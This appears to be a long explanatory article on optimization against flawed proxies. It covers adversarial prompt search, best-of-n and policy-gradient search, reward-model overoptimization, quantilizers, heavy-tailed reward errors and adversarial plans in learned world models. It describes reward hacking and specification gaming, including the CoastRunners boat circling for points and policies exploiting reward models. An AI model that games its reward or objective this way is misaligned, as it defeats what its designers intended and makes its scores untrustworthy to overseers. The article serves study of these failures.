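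The experiment used 371 question-answer pairs and a small Llama model. Plain GCG found ten-token prompts that made the model more confident in the answer than the true question did, but these prompts had almost no fluency. The proposed method starts from a question written by a second model, trained to generate questions from answers. It then makes random edits and accepts or rejects each one so that, in the long run, prompts appear in proportion to their probability under Bayes' rule. The resulting questions were by far the most natural, and the model was only slightly less confident in the answer than with the true question.

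But correcting the score was not enough. When Nando Tezoh and colleagues added the probability of the prompt to the score and ran GCG from random tokens, the resulting prompts were still much less fluent than real questions. Readable prompts scored well, but the search didn't reach them. Fluency is also only another proxy. In earlier work they describe, a fluency penalty produced natural sentences that bore little resemblance to the original question, so a prompt can be easy to read and still mislead people about what the model will do with it.

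## Is a gradient needed, and how far does search get by sampling?

Backpropagation requires the program that computes the score, and much of the real world has no such program. A company, for example, can't differentiate its profits with respect to its decisions. But a searcher who can only observe scores can still use them to estimate slopes, commonly through finite differences, random perturbations or policy gradients. This is a reply to the objection that the results on images and prompts don't carry over to the real world, because a limited optimizer there has to sample options and so will rarely reach an extreme one.

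### Estimating slopes from scores

The nudging method described earlier, called finite differences, needs 150,529 evaluations to compute one gradient of the photograph's score. Each additional input adds only one evaluation per gradient but at least doubles the number of options. The method can still be far too slow. If each evaluation is a week-long experiment, that gradient takes nearly 2,900 years, although a gradient for a problem with ten inputs takes only eleven weeks.

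Noise increases the number of measurements needed. Suppose the true slope is 1 and each measurement of the score has a random error of about 0.01. A nudge of 0.001 changes the score by 0.001, but the difference between two measurements has an error of about 0.014. To reduce that error to a tenth of the change, the searcher has to average about 20,000 pairs of measurements. A nudge of 0.1 avoids the repetition, but the slope may change over that distance.

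Another method changes all the inputs at once. Let u be a random list of +1s and −1s, one for each input, and let h be a small step. The searcher measures the score f at x and at x + hu, and calculates

u · [f(x + hu) − f(x)] / h

For small h, each entry of the result is the slope for that input plus the slopes for all the other inputs with random signs. The other slopes cancel on average, so the average over many random directions approaches the gradient. One estimate takes two evaluations however many inputs there are, but it is very noisy. In the linear example with equal weights, the noise in each entry is 388 times as large as the slope, and the searcher must average about 150,000 directions to reduce the noise to the size of the slope. The total number of evaluations needed still grows in proportion to the number of inputs, but the searcher can start moving after the first two.

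Evolution strategies make the same kind of estimate with a population. The program creates many randomly altered copies of the current candidate, weights each alteration by its score, and moves in the direction of the weighted sum. Because it compares candidates that are some distance apart, it can cross kinks and small plateaus that have no useful slope. The program that evolved fooling images was cruder, since it only kept the best-scoring images and altered them again.

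Combining all the samples achieves far more than keeping only the best one, because keeping only the best discards almost all the information in the scores. Suppose a searcher tries 68,500 random sign patterns on the linear score for the photograph. The best pattern typically achieves about 1.1% of the full gain. If the searcher instead takes the same patterns, multiplies each by its score relative to the starting image, adds up the results, and takes the sign of each total, about three quarters of the signs are correct, which gives half of the full gain.

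### Policy gradients

In reinforcement learning, a program improves a policy, which is a model that gives a probability to each possible action, by trying actions and observing rewards. Let π<sub>θ</sub>(y) be the probability that a policy with parameters θ produces the action or text y, and let R(y) be the reward. The policy gradient is

∇<sub>θ</sub> E[R(y)] = E[R(y) ∇<sub>θ</sub> log π<sub>θ</sub>(y)]

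where E is the average over outputs drawn from the policy. To derive it, write the expected reward as the sum of π<sub>θ</sub>(y)R(y) over all y. The reward for a given y doesn't depend on θ, so only π<sub>θ</sub>(y) has a gradient, and that gradient equals π<sub>θ</sub>(y) times the gradient of its logarithm. The sum is then an average over the policy's own outputs, which the program can estimate by sampling. It differentiates the policy, which it has, and needs only the value of the reward. The world that produces the reward can remain a black box.

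Suppose a policy chooses A with probability p and B otherwise, where p = 1/(1 + e<sup>−θ</sup>). The gradient of the log-probability is 1 − p for A and −p for B. Let p be one half, with a reward of 101 for A and 100 for B. Multiplying the gradient by the reward gives an update of 50.5 when A is sampled and −50 when B is sampled. The average update is 0.25, which favours A, but the noise is about 200 times as large. Subtracting a baseline of 100.5 from both rewards leaves the average unchanged and makes every update exactly 0.25. Real programs can only estimate a good baseline, so some noise remains.

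The noise also grows with the number of decisions behind each reward. If 500 independent choices contribute equally to one reward, the other 499 add noise about 22 times as large as the signal from any one choice, even with a good baseline. The program therefore needs to average about 500 samples to reduce the noise to the size of the signal. Neither backpropagation nor any of the three methods helps on a wide plateau, where every estimated slope is zero.

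Where rewards do vary, sampled experience can lead to strange behaviour. Adam Gleave, a computer scientist, described an example in a 2020 interview with Daniel Filan. He and his colleagues took simulated robots that had learned two-player games by playing against copies of themselves, and trained new opponents to beat them. In a penalty shootout, the new goalkeeper fell over and wriggled on the ground in a contorted position instead of trying to block the ball, and the kicker failed to kick or fell over too. The new opponents trained for at most 20 million time steps, while the robots they beat had trained for 500 million to two billion. The experiments took less than a day on a desktop computer.

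A goalkeeper that moved randomly looked similar but didn't have this effect, so the behaviour was rare enough that it took a search to find. When the experimenters hid the opponent's position from the kicker, the kicker became robust to the attack. In a wrestling version, four-legged robots were harder to exploit than humanoids, whose bodies have more degrees of freedom. If a large option space protected against extreme solutions, the humanoids should have been harder to exploit, although Gleave noted that four-legged robots are also physically more stable.

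### Keeping the best of n

Best-of-n sampling draws n candidates from a model and keeps the one with the highest score. It uses no gradients, so it is the kind of search the objection describes. KL divergence measures how far best-of-n sampling moves the distribution of outputs from the original distribution Q to a new distribution P. It is the sum of P(y) log(P(y)/Q(y)) over all outputs y, which is the average, over outputs drawn from P, of the logarithm of the factor by which each output's probability has changed.

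The divergence has a simple formula if no two outputs have the same score and each is individually very unlikely. Give each output a rank u, the share of the original distribution that scores lower. A single draw is equally likely to have any rank between 0 and 1. The best of n draws has a density of nu<sup>n−1</sup> at rank u, so this is the factor by which the probability changes. Its logarithm is log n + (n − 1) log u, and the average of log u for the best draw is −1/n. The divergence is therefore

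log n − (n − 1)/n

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that this is, in general, an upper limit. The limit is about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000, 12.8 for a million and 26.6 for a trillion. Each further nat takes about 2.7 times as many samples.

Repeated small updates can move a policy much further because the divergence adds up over independent decisions. Suppose a policy chooses the sign of each of the photograph's 150,528 inputs by tossing a coin. If updates bias each coin so that the better sign comes up 75% of the time, each decision diverges from a fair toss by only 0.13 nats, but the total divergence is about 19,700 nats. On average, the updated policy achieves half of the full gain on the linear score. Best-of-n sampling would need about 10<sup>8,552</sup> samples to move as far.

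The objection that a large option space protects against extreme solutions is therefore strongest against pure selection. As with random draws from the whole option space, the chance that selecting from n draws returns an extreme output is at most n times the chance that a single draw is extreme. This protection depends on how often the original model produces extreme outputs rather than on the number of options. A model that produces one once in a thousand draws offers little protection when n is 1,000, even if its option space is enormous.

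### Overoptimization of reward models

Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second network that predicts which of two answers people will prefer and whose score serves as a proxy objective. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the true objective changes as a model is optimized against such a proxy. Collecting enough human judgments would have been expensive, so they replaced people with a "gold" reward model of six billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers from a GPT-3 model, and they used 90% of those labels to train proxies with between three million and three billion parameters. They then optimized the GPT-3 model's answers against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

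The gold score first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, Gao and colleagues fitted these curves:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the methods and depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β, where the divergence is four times as large. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the score would peak at 4 nats, or about 150 samples, and the gain would be gone at 16 nats, or about 24 million samples. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using results for up to 1,000 samples, or about 6 nats, and the curve then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 samples, or about 10 nats.

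For reinforcement learning they used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes as a policy-gradient method that repeatedly makes small updates. Without a penalty on distance, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, whereas in best-of-n it grows with the logarithm of the number of samples. OpenAI's 2022 article *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that in other tasks, such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Reaching 10 nats with best-of-n takes about 60,000 samples for every answer, so OpenAI considered it suitable only for "a small amount of optimization".

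But the same number of nats can mean different amounts of harm with different methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning diverged much further from the initial policy than best-of-n for the same improvement, and also for the same overoptimization. When they compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the gold scores looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning peaked somewhat higher. Some changes to a policy don't affect the score at all, while a tiny, well-aimed change can affect it a great deal. Policy size made little difference to where the gold score peaked, but the proxy was safer to optimize when it was larger or trained on more data.

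Their example answers show how selection changes the output within 10 nats. One prompt asked what is full of holes but still holds water. Among ten samples, the answer a small proxy scored highest was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 samples, it was a sentence about tornadoes, with a much higher proxy score and a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, slightly above the sponge. The wrong answers were ordinary sentences, unlike the strings of fragments that gradient-guided prompt searches return. The pothole's score also shows that the gold model is an imperfect judge, so the fitted curves describe disagreement between two models, and people might disagree with both.

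Random noise in the proxy alone would not explain the falling gold scores. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, then on average the gold score rises by half as much as the proxy and never falls. Gao and colleagues therefore attributed most of the decline to outputs unlike the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers might be better within that data, so the proxy would keep favouring length even after extra length stopped helping.

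Later experiments found that the problem persists when a language model is trained directly on preferences, without a separate reward model as an explicit proxy. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the reinforcement-learning curve also fitted the results of such methods, measured by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers.

In the newest follow-up, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) give a clearer rule for the amount of data. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In their theoretical model, the true scores of possible answers are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. They prove that no policy within K nats of the original can improve the average true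 score by more than σ√(2K), which is 4σ at 8 nats. The improvement also cannot exceed a similar limit in which the logarithm of the number of comparisons replaces K. Past a certain distance, moving further from the original therefore cannot help unless the designers also collect more data. Doubling the second limit requires raising the number of comparisons to roughly its fourth power.

Their measurements fitted this slow growth well and ruled out improvement in proportion to the number of comparisons or its square root. For the smallest proxy, however, the logarithm fitted almost as well as its square root. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n with up to 8,192 samples and a method that reweights the same 8,192 answers, so neither could move more than about 9 nats. The experiments therefore confirm the pattern for selection at a larger scale, but they don't test how far reinforcement learning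 can go. The theorem limits the possible gain but doesn't explain why the true score falls.

### Limiting the distance from ordinary options

If distance from ordinary behaviour matters more than the number of options, designers can try to limit that distance directly. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed one way in a 2016 workshop paper. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the problem with the example of a program that maximizes its stock market winnings regardless of whether it causes a crash. Taylor's alternative, a quantilizer, starts from a base distribution of acceptable actions, such as things people might do, ranks them by the proxy, and picks at random from the top fraction q. *When to use quantilization* gives the same definition.

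Suppose each action a has a base probability b(a) and a hidden cost c(a), which is never negative. Choosing from the top fraction q can multiply the probability of any action by at most 1/q. The expected cost is therefore at most

(1/q) × Σ b(a)c(a)

which is 1/q times the expected cost of the base distribution. Take 1,000 equally likely plans, one of which has a cost of 1,000 while the rest have none. The average cost is 1. If the proxy ranks the disastrous plan first, a maximizer chooses it and incurs a cost of 1,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks from the top 100 plans, so it chooses the disaster with probability 1/100, and its expected cost is 10. That is exactly the limit. The same limit would hold with 10<sup>30</sup> plans, because the number of options doesn't appear in the calculation.

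Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee: it multiplies no output's probability by more than n, so its expected harm is at most n times that of the base distribution. Both guarantees are useful only if the base distribution is already very safe. If one action in a billion is ruinous, a quantilizer with q of one in a million could choose a ruinous action once in every thousand decisions. The guarantee also weakens when people almost never achieve the goal. Reliably finding a plan with a base probability of 10<sup>−30</sup> would require a q about that small, and the bound would then allow expected harm 10<sup>30</sup> times that of the base distribution.

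Repeated decisions weaken the bound further. Three choices with q = 0.1 can make a particular sequence 1,000 times as likely as before, and 100 choices can make one up to 10<sup>100</sup> times as likely. Under an assumption about the independence of costs, *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* addresses this by adding a penalty to the reward. It also gives an efficient algorithm for computing the resulting policy.

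*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) offers a theoretical reason to limit how hard a program optimizes. It gives conditions under which random behaviour is safe but a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed proxy tends to cause a catastrophe. In the paper's simplest model, each outcome is independently safe or unsafe, and only some outcomes are attainable. If 1% of outcomes are safe and each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, a proxy must contain at least 2.3 million bits of information about human preferences to lead to a safe outcome half the time. This is only about 290 kilobytes, but they argue that realistic cases would require vastly more.

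A large set of outcomes is dangerous in this model because the designers have to specify safe alternatives for many different circumstances. This conclusion depends heavily on assuming that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about another. A reward model can generalize from its examples, but Marklund and colleagues consider only a simple form of generalization, in which outcomes fall into known groups of equal value. They also prove that for any amount of information, however small, some proxy does better than the uninformed baseline if the optimizer stays close enough to that baseline. Limited optimization can therefore help, but the proof doesn't show that it will help with the proxy developers have.

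Developers usually limit distance with a reward penalty proportional to the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that, in their setting, this penalty worked much like early stopping and didn't improve the gold score at a given distance. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) identified a deeper problem when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential as the error grows.

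Suppose the base model produces outputs with a proxy score above t with probability 1/t<sup>3</sup>. When t is one million, that is one output in 10<sup>18</sup>. A new policy could produce such outputs once in 100,000 times and otherwise behave as before. Its average proxy score would rise by at least 10, but its KL divergence from the base model would be only about 0.0003 nats. If the high scores are errors, people gain nothing. With an exponential tail, where the probability is e<sup>−t</sup>, the same change would require about 10 nats. KL divergence is an average over all outputs, so it can stay small while the probability of a rare output rises by a factor of 10<sup>13</sup>. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 could raise that probability at most tenfold.

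Kwa and colleagues prove that when the proxy score is heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any desired average score while staying within any positive limit on divergence from the base model. Their result for language models assumes that the reward depends only on the finished text, as it usually does in training on human preferences. If the true value is light-tailed, it approaches a level no higher than the base model's as the divergence shrinks to zero, however high the proxy score goes. The theorem doesn't show that training will find such policies, and they think training with a simple penalty more often leads to a different result.

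Kwa and colleagues also prove a more encouraging theorem. If the error and the true value are both light-tailed and independent, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes the true value grow without bound. This can fail without independence. Suppose the proxy is accurate for very good and very bad answers but has large random errors for mediocre ones. The highest scores then come mostly from mediocre answers, even though the errors average zero. They suggest that this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw the true score fall, although heavy-tailed errors in OpenAI's reward models are another possibility.

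To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models. The scores of 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked approximately normal, and therefore light-tailed, but the same reward model's scores for random tokens were less clear. They then searched for extreme inputs with a fast method related to GCG. The best text they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the Llama model would produce it with probability about e<sup>−1,340</sup>. A policy that returned it 1% of the time would move 13.35 nats from the base model and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. For these models, the KL penalty would make that text a very poor way to raise the score.

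Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, and a better search might find much higher scores among the more than 10<sup>2,000</sup> possible texts. Designers can avoid the heavy-tailed problem by keeping the reward between a floor and a ceiling, but this can make the proxy less accurate. For example, a trading program with such limits would get the same reward for a huge gain as for a large one, and the same penalty for a huge loss as for a large one.

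## Does the finding carry over from images to plans of action?

In robotics experiments, searches over plans have found counterparts to fooling images: plans that a learned model scores highly but that fail when carried out. Some of these searches followed gradients, while others only sampled plans. A classifier scores an image directly, but a planner has to predict a plan's outcome before scoring it. This difference matters for edge instantiation because both the prediction and the score can be wrong.

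### Planning with a world model

A world model is a learned model that predicts the results of a sequence of actions. In these experiments, an encoder network turns each image into a list of numbers called the latent state. A second network, the predictor, takes a latent state and an action and predicts the next latent state. Developers train the predictor on recorded sequences of images and actions until its predictions are close to what followed in the recordings.

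To plan, a user supplies an image of the goal. The program gives the predictor the current state and the first action of a candidate plan, then the predicted state and the second action, and so on to the end. The predicted cost of the plan is

‖ẑ − g‖²

where ẑ is the last predicted state, g is the latent state of the goal image, and the bars stand for distance. A low cost is good. Errors can build up along the way, because each prediction is the starting point for the next.

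Backpropagation through the predictor gives the slope of this cost with respect to every action. Gradient-based planning starts from random actions and repeatedly changes them in the direction that lowers the cost, just as the image searches change colour values.

The cross-entropy method (CEM) needs no gradient. It draws many action sequences from a bell curve, scores the predicted outcome of each, keeps the best few and fits a new bell curve to them. Suppose a plan is just the distance to push a block. The program might first try distances around 0 centimetres and find that the best ones are between 12 and 20. It then draws the next batch around 16, with a smaller spread. After the last round, it returns the centre of the curve. Like best-of-n sampling, CEM draws samples, but it uses the scores of one batch to choose where to draw the next.

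A typical plan in these experiments has 25 actions of two numbers each, or 50 numbers in all. If each number had only ten settings, there would be 10<sup>50</sup> possible plans. A common version of CEM examines 300 plans in each of 30 rounds, for a total of 9,000.

### Gradient planning and its repair

In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) compared the predicted cost of plans with their true cost in a simulator on 50 unseen problems from PointMaze, a task in which a ball has to reach a target in a maze. Gradient planning steadily lowered the predicted cost but hardly improved the true cost, so the gap grew as the search went on. With CEM, there was practically no gap.

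They suggest two reasons. Gradient steps may lead smoothly to latent states unlike the training data, where the predictions are poor. The cost may also have many bad local minima, since training rewards accurate predictions and does nothing to make its slopes useful for search.

They tried one remedy for each. For the first, they ran the gradient planner, carried out its plans in the simulator, and trained the world model on the actual outcomes. For the second, they adapted the adversarial training used for classifiers into a method that needs no simulator. They used a single gradient step to shift the recorded states and actions slightly in the direction that most increased the prediction error, then trained the model to still predict the original next state.

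The table shows results over 50 problems per task. The planner could observe the new state and replan as it went. The figures are percentages of problems solved for the first four tasks, and similarity scores from 0 to 100 for Rope and Granular, in which a robot arm arranges a rope or small particles.

| Task | Gradient planning, original model | After training on the planner's own plans | After adversarial training | CEM, original model |
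|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT (push a T-shaped block) | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
| PointMaze | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |
| Wall (go through a door) | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |
| Reacher (two-jointed arm) | 42 | – | 76 | 66 |
| Granular | 74 | – | 79 | 80 |
| Rope | 18 | – | 39 | 39 |

After adversarial training, gradient planning roughly matched or beat CEM in about a tenth of the time. Some of the differences are small (98 against 92 is three problems out of 50), but gradient planning did better than it had with the original model on every task.

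The other remedy, training the model on data from the states where the planner finds errors, helped on PointMaze but not on the other two tasks, and the gap between predicted and true cost didn't shrink. This failure is more surprising, because the data should have helped if the errors arose from the model never having seen such states. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that missing data isn't necessarily the cause and that the shape of the cost matters more. They trained on only 500 to 6,000 of these corrected sequences, in a single pass, so more training might work better.

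Adversarial training made the cost smoother and so easier to search, which by the earlier argument should help a planner reach extremes. But it also removed some of the places where the predicted cost was wrongly low, and the plans improved.

Agrawal and colleagues also tested both kinds of planning on human body movements, where each action consists of 48 numbers. For the longest plans, CEM, which relies on sampling, did worse than gradient planning, even with the original model. As in the linear example, a larger option space weakened the sampling-based search.

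In *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models*, Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues (2026) describe another planner, which optimizes the intermediate states of a plan along with its actions so that it can work on all parts of the plan at once. They found that a tiny change to a state far from the goal could make the world model predict arrival at the goal in one step, without any action. They compare this to adversarial examples for image classifiers. Their planner therefore blocks the gradients with respect to the states that go into the model and keeps the ones with respect to actions. On PushT with 40-step plans, it succeeded on 59.0% of problems, compared with 46.6% when the state gradients were left in.

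Psenka and colleagues prove that if a differentiable score ignores the blocked gradients, its best solutions can't all be physically consistent plans. Their planner has to return to ordinary gradient steps at intervals, and without these its success rate was 1.6%. They measured success inside the learned world model, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the plans would have worked in the simulator.

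Their results for longer plans support the local-peaks version of the objection. When they doubled the plan length from 40 to 80 steps, which squares the number of possible plans, CEM's success rate fell from 61.4% to 2.8% and their own planner's fell from 59.0% to 10.4%. A good PushT plan often has to move away from the goal before approaching it, so a search that requires steady progress gets stuck. In these cases, the planners mostly failed to find any plan, sound or misleading, that the model predicted would work.

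### When more search makes a plan worse

Tian and colleagues found that sampling was not safer than following gradients on other tasks, although CEM's good record on PointMaze suggests that it may be. They took three published world models (DINO-WM, LeWM and JEPA-WM) and ran the planner's current plan in a simulator after every round of search, instead of only at the end. They call a plan adversarial if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but it doesn't reach it in the simulator.

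In the Wall task, an agent has to get from one room to another through a door. With DINO-WM, CEM's success rate over 148 problems peaked at 0.56 after 11 rounds, fell to 0.39 after 30, and was 0.28 in a search of 60 rounds. The predicted cost fell throughout. On Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, the success rate fell from 0.68 to 0.64, and on TwoRoom, another task with a door, it fell from 0.80 to 0.77.

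CEM often found a good plan and then discarded it. On 52% of the Wall problems that it solved in some round, its final plan failed. Tian and colleagues could compare the successful plan with the failing final plan on 61 Wall problems and 21 Cube problems, and in every case the failing plan had the lower predicted cost.

Some candidates score well because they are good plans, others because the model underestimates their cost, and CEM keeps both kinds. Suppose the predicted cost is the true cost plus an independent error, and in one round the candidates' true costs have a variance of 85 and the errors a variance of 15. On average, 85% of any difference in predicted cost between two candidates then reflects a difference in true cost. As the rounds go on, the candidates become more alike. If the variance of the true costs shrinks to 12 while that of the errors stays at 15, the share falls to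 12/27, or 44%.

These illustrative numbers match what Tian and colleagues measured on Wall, where the share was 85% in round 10 and 44% in round 20. But independent errors can't be the whole explanation, because with them selection would still improve the true cost on average, only more slowly. For the plans to get worse, the errors must make bad plans in particular look better than they are.

Tian and colleagues traced the errors on Wall to a mistake in the data. In the recorded images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but in the positions stored alongside them it moves only one. The model learned both rates. To move the predicted position by ten units, a plan needs actions that add up to ten, and in the simulator these move the agent twenty. The search therefore favoured actions that were too large. After the model was trained further on corrected positions, CEM's success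 rate rose to 0.82 and the share of solved problems that it lost fell from 52% to 5%.

The worst result thus depended on a human mistake in one dataset, and cleaner data would have given a much milder result. But the faulty model had a normal error on held-out data, so developers who relied on that usual check would have had no warning that a planner could exploit the fault.

### Limits, detectors and the round-trip check

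Forbidding actions outside the range of the training data reduced the share of lost problems on Wall from 52% to 37%. On Cube, the share stayed at 16%, because only 3% of the actions had been outside the range. The plans there consisted of ordinary actions, but the model mispredicted the result of combining them. Limiting each action separately does not prevent such errors. The limit also slightly lowered overall success on Cube and TwoRoom, so it excluded some useful actions.

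Detecting the bad plans worked no better. A standard measure of a detector is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen failing plan as more suspicious than a randomly chosen successful one, with 0.5 for guessing. Detectors that used only the model's predictions scored between 0.46 and 0.63. The size of the planned actions was a slightly better clue on Wall (0.61 to 0.63) but not on Cube. The search had found plans whose predicted ending looked right, so a reviewer who saw only the prediction would have seen an ordinary success. For nearly all the adversarial plans, that ending was as close to the training data as a real image is.

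Tian and colleagues' fix, the round-trip check, compares the planned actions with the predicted states. They trained a small network on real recordings to infer what an agent did between two successive states. During planning, the network infers actions from the predicted states. If those states show a short move but the planned actions add up to a long one, the program penalizes the plan.

The world models predict one state for every five actions, so many sets of actions fit the same pair of states. For example, five steps of one unit and one step of five units can end in the same place. The network therefore infers only the sum of the five actions. On TwoRoom, it predicted the sum almost perfectly, while a network that predicted the separate actions did no better than predicting their average.

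The next table shows all thirteen combinations of model, task and planner. MPPI is another gradient-free planner, which averages sampled plans and gives more weight to those with a low predicted cost. The last column gives the share of problems solved in some round that the final plan failed. (For MPPI, that column uses the averaged plan, and the success rates use a sampled one.)

| World model and task | Planner | Success alone | Success with the check | Solved problems lost |
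|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | MPPI | 0.24 | 0.55 | 68% |
| DINO-WM, Wall | CEM | 0.39 | 0.76 | 52% |
| LeWM, Reacher | CEM | 0.37 | 0.41 | 47% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | MPPI | 0.56 | 0.94 | 32% |
| LeWM, Cube | MPPI | 0.62 | 0.72 | 17% |
| LeWM, Cube | CEM | 0.64 | 0.79 | 16% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | CEM | 0.71 | 0.75 | 14% |
| LeWM, PushT | CEM | 0.82 | 0.81 | 8% |
| LeWM, TwoRoom | CEM | 0.77 | 0.81 | 7% |
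| LeWM, TwoRoom | MPPI | 0.86 | 0.80 | 7% |
| JEPA-WM, PushT | CEM | 0.67 | 0.52 | 6% |
| DINO-WM, PushT | CEM | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0% |
| DINO-WM, PointMaze | CEM | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0% |

In seven of the thirteen settings, the final plan failed on between 14% and 68% of the problems that the search had already solved, and the check raised success in all seven. In the other six, the check did not significantly improve success, and the measured success rate fell in five of them. The check adds at most 3.1% to the planning time. On Wall, it also did better than stopping the search at its best round (0.56) or penalizing plans on which five world models disagreed (0.61).

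The penalty becomes part of the score that the planner optimizes, so a longer search might find plans that satisfy the check but still fail. This may have happened on Wall, where doubling the number of rounds reduced success with the check from 0.76 to 0.65. On Cube, success rose slightly, from 0.79 to 0.82.

### Why CEM looked safe on PointMaze

Agrawal and colleagues wrote that CEM "appears more robust to model error", which seems to conflict with the results on Wall, but Tian and colleagues also found CEM reliable in the case both papers share, DINO-WM on PointMaze. It solved all 50 problems and later lost none of them. The search method alone therefore doesn't determine whether planning is reliable, because the same planner with the same kind of world model was reliable on one task and unreliable on another, where the model had a systematic error.

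Replanning also hides some failures. In Agrawal and colleagues' tests, the planner carried out part of a plan, observed the result and planned again, so it could recover from a bad start. CEM solved 82% of the Wall problems this way. Tian and colleagues found a similar rise, from 0.39 with a single full search to 0.88 with two plans, each from a search that stopped after ten rounds. Replanning is often possible for a household robot, but not for a planner that makes one irreversible decision.

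Tian and colleagues didn't test gradient planning, and Agrawal and colleagues measured the gap between predicted and true cost only on PointMaze. So these experiments don't show how gradient planning compares with CEM on a task where CEM goes wrong. They do show that a search without a gradient can find misleading plans after examining 9,000 candidates or fewer, a tiny fraction of the possibilities.

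### Errors of prediction and errors of objective

These failures aren't yet examples of edge instantiation. Let F(a) be what happens if someone carries out plan a, P(a) what the world model predicts will happen, and S the score the planner maximizes. The planner looks for a plan with a high S(P(a)).

In an error of prediction, S(P(a)) is high but S(F(a)) is low, so the plan fails by the planner's own measure, as when the agent on Wall ends up on the wrong side of the wall. In an error of objective, the prediction is accurate and S(F(a)) is high, but people don't want the result. Edge instantiation is a claim about the best ways of meeting a formal goal, so it concerns only errors of objective.

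The hospital's proxy objective is short recorded waiting times. If it closes a ward because of a faulty forecast that this will shorten the queue, it will soon see the mistake in its own figures. But the figures will improve as predicted if it starts recording patients as arriving only when a doctor is free.

Improving the world model therefore has opposite effects on the two problems. It removes errors of prediction, as the corrected labels did on Wall. It does not fix an error in the objective, and may make that error easier to exploit, since the planner can now predict which unusual plans will really raise the score. If a planner keeps choosing plans that fail, those failures would limit what it could do with a bad objective.

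An earlier case of a prediction error comes from a learned version of the computer game *Doom*. In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber reported training a small player program entirely inside this world model, using an evolutionary search without gradients. The program found a way of moving that stopped the model's monsters from shooting fireballs, and even made fireballs disappear as they started to form. The real game doesn't work like that, so the strategy was useless there. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from AI research, quotes their report.

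The image experiments show errors of objective. The classifier actually gives a fooling image a probability of 99.99%, and nothing later lowers that score. The same is true of an answer that a reward model overrates. So adversarial plans are weaker evidence for edge instantiation than fooling images are, even though the search finds such plans in much the same way as adversarial examples. The plans mainly show that a search over sequences of actions can also exploit a learned network. A planner whose objective was a learned network might exploit that network's errors in the same way.

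Errors of prediction are also easier to catch, because the prediction can be compared with something more reliable. *New certified lower bounds for the moving sofa problem* (2026) gives an example from geometry, the puzzle of the largest object that can pass through a corridor with bends. It describes a search that used a quick approximation, which checked for collisions at certain points along the path. The search spread the path's control points about 30% further apart, so the program tested fewer places where the object might hit a wall. The score rose to 1.890, but a proper recalculation gave 1.841, and the apparent gain disappeared. The paper predicts the same problem for searches with and without gradients, and recommends recalculating at times the optimizer can't anticipate.

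For a plan, a real-world trial can replace the recalculation if the trial is safe. A trial can't reveal an error in the objective, because it confirms the high score. To find that error, someone has to look at the result and judge whether it is what people wanted.

Some cases change category depending on where the solution has to work. Dharna and colleagues describe simulated hide-and-seek players that learned to surf on boxes by exploiting a quirk of the physics program. In the simulator, this was an effective strategy that nobody had intended. If the aim had been to train robots, it would have been an error of prediction, since real boxes don't move that way. In *Specification gaming*, an article from the AI company DeepMind, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) point out that real systems have comparable flaws. For example, software that directs traffic may contain security holes, and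 a plan that exploits one would work in the real world.

### Evidence from specification gaming

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the literal wording of an objective without achieving what its designers intended. By 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 examples. Many come from reinforcement learning, including policy-gradient methods, in which a program learns from scores it actually receives. Such a program doesn't need a world model, so a high score in its own environment can't be a false prediction.

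The best-known example dates from 2016, when Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a program that they and their colleagues had trained to play the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*. They had assumed that the game's score would reflect the aim of finishing the race, but players also get points for hitting targets along the way. The program found a lagoon where the boat could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20% more than human players, according to the account that Dharna and colleagues reproduce.

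This looks like a small case of edge instantiation. The strategy is strange and doesn't resemble racing. Progress along the course, the attribute missing from the score, fell to almost nothing, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem. Dharna and colleagues think the boat probably wouldn't have circled forever if the targets had been elsewhere or the course had had no lagoon. The strange solution required both a flawed objective and an option space containing such a solution within reach of the search.

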